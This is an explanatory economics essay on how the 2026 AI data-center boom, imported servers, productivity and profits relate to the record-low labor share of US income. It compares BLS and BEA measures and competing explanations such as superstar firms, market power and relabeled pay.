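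*'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) cites customs data compiled by the economist Joseph Politano for "large computers", the category that includes AI servers. Net imports rose from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. The extra $400 billion is about 1.2 percent of GDP. Spread over two and a half years, it would have raised investment by around half a percent of GDP each year, but the imports would have canceled the whole amount in the GDP calculation.

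Imports fully cancel out the investment in a server only if foreigners made the whole server. When an American company designs the chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it, part of the price is income earned in the United States and belongs in American GDP. Much of that income is profit, so this part of the boom raises both output and capital's share of it.

The boom looks bigger in measures of demand than in measures of production. Purchases by American households and businesses, excluding inventories, grew at a 5.8 percent rate in the third quarter, but that total includes imported servers. The second quarter had a similar gap. Batten (2026) reported in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* that spending on equipment and intellectual property was strong, but that trade subtracted 1.1 percentage points from growth, partly because imports rose 12.5 percent.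 GDP growth was then estimated at only 1.5 percent, which BEA has since raised to 2.2 percent.

A building boom also adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If the company in the example spends another 100 the next year, GDP stays 40 higher than otherwise, but the spending adds nothing to that year's growth. If the company stops spending, GDP loses the 40 and growth is lower that year. Construction also uses labor, so the added output doesn't necessarily raise output per hour.

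It is hard to say what would have happened without the boom. Roytburg quotes a Chicago manager who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession if not for data centers. But some of the electricians working on data centers might otherwise have been wiring houses. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions for data centers also compete with everyone else for credit, and higher long-term interest rates discourage homebuilding.

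BEA's release does not separate AI spending from other investment, so it does not directly show how much building AI adds to growth. Any gain from using AI has to show up in output per hour, mixed with everything else that affects it.

### How much of the productivity gain comes from AI

Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. Daco credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and cost discipline, including slower hiring after companies overhired during the pandemic, Roytburg reports. In his view, AI has so far concentrated the gains further in a few large firms.

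By contrast, Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI was already visible in the data. He said a productivity take-off had begun, because statisticians had cut their estimates of job growth while output kept growing strongly. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025.

The same arithmetic applies to anything that lets output grow with few new hires, including the cost discipline that Daco describes. The timing also favors Daco's explanation. Productivity growth had already picked up by 2024, when workers reported that AI saved them little time, and over the latest year it was slower than Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025, even though more people were using better tools. But a decade of ordinary automation does not easily explain why productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, because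 that decade overlaps with the 2010s, when productivity grew slowly.

Surveys of the time AI saves American workers give a rough upper limit on its contribution to growth. If every additional hour they report saving had become output, AI would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth since late 2024, or about a sixth of the 2.1 percent. AI could therefore be making a real contribution while most of the growth comes from elsewhere. The limit covers only time that workers notice saving, so it would miss AI systems that do whole jobs with no worker to report on them.

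National productivity figures can be wrong in either direction. When firms adopt AI, the costs come before the benefits, a pattern called the J-curve, so national productivity looks too low at first. New equipment also raises output per hour, and the United States has installed a great deal of it, which can make productivity look too high. Total factor productivity would correct for the added equipment, but its estimates are published later and less often.

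Economists faced the same problem with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and growth did not speed up until the second half of the 1990s. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson (2026) discussed such "productivity puzzles" in November in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions*. The computer example shows that a technology can absorb years of heavy investment before the gain appears in national figures, so ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is not proof that AI has failed.

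### Why the two official labor shares differ

Labor's share of income is at or near its lowest recorded level by both official measures. In nonfarm business, it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (BLS, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter by BEA's measure, which covers the whole economy.

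The gap arises because BLS and BEA count different things. The BLS measure excludes government, nonprofits, and the rent that BEA treats homeowners as paying themselves. That rent counts as income but includes no pay for work. BLS also adds an estimate for the labor of the self-employed. The table ignores farms and uses illustrative round figures that reproduce both published shares.

| Part of the economy | Total income | Employees' pay | Labor of the self-employed |
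|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 76 | 36.5 | 3.6 |
| Government and nonprofits | 15 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Owner-occupied homes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole economy | 100 | 49.6 | 3.6 |

BEA's share is 49.6 percent. The BLS share for the business sector is 52.8 percent, which is 36.5 for employees plus 3.6 for the self-employed, divided by 76. Without the self-employed, the business share would be 48 percent, lower than BEA's. A headline claim that workers now get less than half of national income is correct for employees, but the share for everyone who works is higher.

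The labor share probably did not recover in the third quarter, even though the BLS figure rose from 52.8 to 53.0 percent. BEA revised the national accounts in September, between the two releases, so the figures may not be comparable. Unit labor costs, which are compensation per unit of real output, fell at a 0.7 percent rate in the third quarter. The labor share is unit labor costs divided by the price of output, so it declined again unless business prices fell at least as fast. If it did decline, the revised second-quarter figure must be above 52.8 percent.

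BEA's series goes back further and shows how long the decline has lasted.

| Year | Employees' compensation, percent of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5 |
| 1970 | 58.4 |
| 2000 | 56.6 |
| 2019 | 53.3 |
| 2022 | 51.7 |
| 2025 | 50.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6 |

International Business Times reports that employee compensation is on course to fall below half of gross domestic income in 2026, and calls this the first such year since records began in 1929. The share was also below half in 1929, according to BEA's *Shares of gross domestic income*, so 2026 would be the first such year since then. The low share in 1929 did not mean that owners of capital were taking an unusual amount from employees, because far more Americans then were self-employed farmers and shopkeepers, whose earnings do not count as compensation.

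### What happened to profits

Published figures for profits range from about 12 to 15 percent of GDP, mostly because they define profit differently. Profit can be measured before or after corporate tax, and with or without what American companies earn abroad. BEA also removes gains that come only from rising prices of goods in stock, and replaces the depreciation companies claim for tax with its own estimate of how fast equipment wears out. The depreciation adjustment matters when companies are buying many servers, because tax rules often let them write off equipment much faster than it wears out.

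BEA's figures show that profits rose as a share of GDP in the third quarter. Profits from current production rose by $206 billion at an annual rate, after a rise of $384 billion in the second quarter. Current-dollar GDP, which is about $33 trillion, grew at a 6.2 percent rate, or roughly $490 billion in the quarter. The rise in profits was therefore about two fifths as large as the rise in GDP, and profits are much less than two fifths of GDP by any measure. The comparison is loose because these profits include foreign earnings and GDP does not.

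Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, reports after-tax profits of 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter, "up from" 12.9 percent in the second, which cannot be right. The 12.9 is probably a mistake for 11.9, because Trading Economics' *United States Corporate Profits* lists second-quarter profits of $3,877 billion, or about 11.9 percent of GDP. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, uses a measure that gives a higher share but also finds that profits are extremely high.

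The labor share can fall without the profit share rising, because income also goes to interest, rent, depreciation, taxes and the self-employed. Between 2021 and 2022, compensation's share of gross domestic income fell by 1.4 percentage points in BEA's figures as of late 2025. The share going to domestic after-tax profits also fell, from 9.4 to 8.9 percent in BEA's series. One likely reason is the end of pandemic subsidies, which BEA subtracts from taxes when it adds up income. Both shares hardly changed over the next two years.

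International Business Times reports that domestic profits before tax were 23.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Current-dollar GDP grew by about 6 percent over the year. Growth at those rates would raise profits' share by roughly a sixth. Compensation's share fell by more than a percentage point over about the same period. This looks much more like a shift of income from employees to shareholders than the figures for 2022 to 2024 did.

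### Movement between industries and change within them

Industries differ greatly in how much of their income goes to workers. The national labor share can therefore fall because activity moves toward industries that pay a smaller share in wages, or because the share falls within each industry. Suppose hospitals pay 80 percent of their value added to staff, data centers pay 20 percent, and each makes up half of the economy. The national share is 50 percent. If data centers grow to 60 percent of the economy and nothing else changes, the national share drops to 44 percent. It also drops to 44 percent if the two industries stay the same size and the share each pays to staff falls by 6 points.

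Economists at the New York Fed made this split for payroll, which is pay without benefits, across fourteen sectors. They reported in a June 2026 Liberty Street Economics post that the fall between 2019 and 2024 came entirely from changes within sectors. The same was true from 1999 to 2004 and from 2007 to 2012. The pandemic moved a lot of activity between sectors, but most of that movement quickly faded.

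The analysis uses only fourteen sectors, which limits what it can show about AI. At Oracle, growth came from a data center business that needs few people, while the software business was nearly flat. If both belong to the same sector, the split counts this shift as change within an industry, even if neither business cut anyone's pay. The data also end in 2024, before the largest imports of servers and most of the layoffs that employers attributed to AI.

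### Superstar firms, market power and relabeled pay

Sales can also move between firms in the same industry. David Autor, David Dorn and three colleagues argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that globalization and new technology help the most productive firms in each industry win more of the market. These firms earn high profits on each sale and spend a smaller share of their value added on pay, so the industry's labor share falls as they grow.

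Suppose an ordinary firm pays workers 70 percent of its value added and a superstar firm pays them 50 percent. If each has value added of 100, the industry's labor share is 60 percent. If the superstar firm's value added grows to 140 and the ordinary firm's shrinks to 60, the labor share falls to 56 percent, although neither firm has changed the percentage it pays workers. Autor and colleagues found that most of the actual fall in the labor share came from this kind of shift between firms, and that the labor share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated.

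Their account fits the New York Fed's result, because sales that move from one retailer to another stay within retail. It also suggests that if large companies use AI better than small ones and so gain customers, the national labor share will fall even if those large companies keep all their staff. Daco expects something like this and says early gains from new technologies usually go to large firms at the frontier.

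Market power is another explanation for the same figures. A firm that faces weaker competition can raise its prices above its costs without producing more. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American markup rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of that rise, partly because it depends on which expenses count as marginal. The market power and superstar explanations are also hard to separate, since a company may win its position by being better than its rivals and later keep it by obstructing them.

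Baker lists concentration along with weaker unions, longer and stronger patents and copyrights, and lower corporate taxes. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics adds tariffs and lower interest costs, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Not all of these causes shift income from labor to capital. A corporate tax cut raises after-tax profit at the government's expense and doesn't change the measured labor share. Lower interest costs move money from lenders to shareholders, both of whom receive capital income.

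AI alone does not appear to explain the rise in profits across industries. Baker reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303 percent in computers and electronics and 270 percent in information, the industries closest to the AI boom. But they also rose 292 percent in chemicals (mostly drugs) and 590 percent in fossil fuels, and they doubled in retail. Current-dollar GDP grew 53.5 percent over the same period.

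Part of the long decline in labor's share of income reflects a change in how income is classified. A dentist who owns her practice might earn 300 a year from it. If she takes it all as salary, it counts as labor income. If she takes 120 as salary and 180 as profit from a company whose earnings pass directly to her tax return, she owes less payroll tax. National accounts then record the 180 as capital income, although her work and total earnings are the same. The adjustment for the self-employed doesn't correct for this, because an owner who draws a salary from her own corporation counts as its employee.

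American tax reform in 1986 made companies of this kind much more attractive. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated that owners' relabeled income accounts for about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share since the late 1970s. That third is neither growth nor a shift of income from workers to capital. But the relabeling built up over decades, so it is a poor explanation for a drop of more than a point in little over a year.

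### What the timing implies for AI

Most of the decline in compensation's share of gross domestic income happened before ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022. The share fell 8.8 points between 1970 and the third quarter of 2026, and 6.7 of those points, about three quarters, were lost by 2022. Whatever caused the earlier decline could still be lowering the share, so AI is not needed to explain why it is low.

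The New York Fed economists go further and find nothing unusual in the labor share's decline since the pandemic. Before 2000, the labor share typically rose in a recession, fell in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, the late rise mostly didn't happen. They think the pandemic episode looks more like the pre-2000 pattern, and they see little evidence that it will develop differently.

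JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli finds that returns on capital at nonfinancial corporations rose at a different time, around the pandemic, and stayed higher, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. This rise also came before most companies used generative AI.

AI could explain more of the decline since 2025, which has been faster. Compensation's share fell only 0.8 points from 2022 to 2025, on BEA's revised figures, then another 1.3 points by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centers, use of AI at work and layoffs attributed to AI all rose quickly in that later period. But oil prices also rose, which increased energy companies' profits and reduced real pay.

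The time-saving surveys help estimate how much AI contributed to the fall in labor's share. If AI added a third of a percentage point to productivity growth and nothing to real hourly pay, labor's share would fall by about a third of one percent of its level in a year. The BLS share fell by 1.7 percent of its level over the year to the third quarter, so on those assumptions, the use of AI at work explains at most about a fifth of the decline.

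AI could have done more than that in other ways. If employers hire fewer people because they expect to automate, workers have less leverage to ask for raises, whether or not the software works yet. The boom in data center construction also raises chip companies' profits before anyone uses the data centers, which would lower labor's share of income even if AI never replaced any employees.

Comparing countries helps test whether technology lowered labor's share of income, since companies everywhere could buy much the same computers and software. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that the share had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s, and they attributed about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton later showed that many countries' figures for corporations include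 housing and self-employed people, which the American figures mostly exclude. Once they measured the countries the same way, labor's share was fairly stable in the major European economies but had clearly declined in the United States. If they are right, technology alone cannot explain the American decline, and differences in competition, unions or tax explain more of it. Both studies predate generative AI, so they are not direct evidence about the fall since 2025.

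### Whether a falling share takes anything from workers

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues that labor's share can fall without a transfer from workers to owners, because workers can be better off with a smaller share of a larger total. A transfer requires workers to end up with less than they would otherwise have had, and labor's share doesn't measure that.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. Without AI, output would grow to 104 next year and the labor share would stay at 60 percent. With AI, the labor share falls to 57 percent, and whether workers earn more than they would have without AI depends on how much output grows.

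| | Output | Pay | Labor share | Income of owners and lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| Next year without AI | 104 | 62.4 | 60% | 41.6 |
| Next year, large gain from AI | 112 | 63.8 | 57% | 48.2 |
| Next year, small gain from AI | 106 | 60.4 | 57% | 45.6 |

With the large gain, workers get 1.4 more than they would have without AI. Owners gain far more, but none of it comes from workers. With the small gain, pay still rises from this year to next, but workers get 2 less than they would have without AI. Owners gain 4, half from extra output and half from workers. In both cases, an observer sees output and pay rise and labor's share fall by 3 points.

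Real pay in 2026 has been close to flat. Hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter after adjusting for consumer inflation. Real weekly earnings, which exclude benefits and depend on hours worked, were essentially unchanged in the first half, according to Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026). Daco described real compensation in the second quarter as flat or slightly falling. Average workers have therefore not taken the large pay cut that a record low share might suggest, but they have received little of the growth in output per hour. Tabarrok's point is reassuring for them only if pay would have been even weaker without the changes that raised profits.

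Baker treats the shift as money that workers and the public could have had. He calculates that if after-tax profits had stayed at 5.8 percent of GDP, their share in 2000, about $2.1 trillion a year, or $15,400 per household, would go elsewhere. The calculation assumes that GDP would have been just as large with lower profits, which Tabarrok's argument gives reason to doubt. Starting in 2000 also makes the result larger, because compensation's share that year was higher than in any year since 1993.

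Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, puts more weight on bargaining power. In *Getting Back to Full Employment* (2013), he and Baker argued that most workers share in growth only when jobs are plentiful enough for employers to compete for staff. On that view, higher productivity makes raises possible but not certain, and a falling compensation share is a sign that workers lacked the power to claim their part. BEA's figures give this some support. Compensation's share rose from 55.0 to 56.6 percent between 1997 and 2000, and from 52.2 to 53.3 percent between 2014 and 2019, as unemployment fell to low levels in both periods. In 2026, by contrast, hiring is weak.

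The two readings differ less over the figures than over how much companies would have invested if profits had been lower. Tabarrok's case is strongest if high profits are the reward for investment that would not have happened without them, and Bernstein's if companies would have made the same investment while paying higher wages. Oracle raised money so easily that modestly higher pay would probably not have stopped it from building data centers, but a company close to its borrowing limit might have had to choose between raising pay and investing.

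Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, contrasts a future in which AI is cheap and widely shared with one in which its gains are concentrated. National accounts would look different in each. If AI is cheap and many firms can use it, competition should lower the prices of goods and services made with it, so that real pay rises even for people who don't use it, and profit margins should come back down. If a few companies control the best systems or the computing power they need, output may grow just as fast, but prices will fall less and profits will stay high.

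The record profits of 2026 better fit a future in which gains stay concentrated, but a technology's early years may not predict its later ones. Roytburg notes that in the 1990s a handful of companies made the first investments and took the first gains, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. AI may not follow that timetable, and Daco thinks labor's share could fall below even 50 percent.
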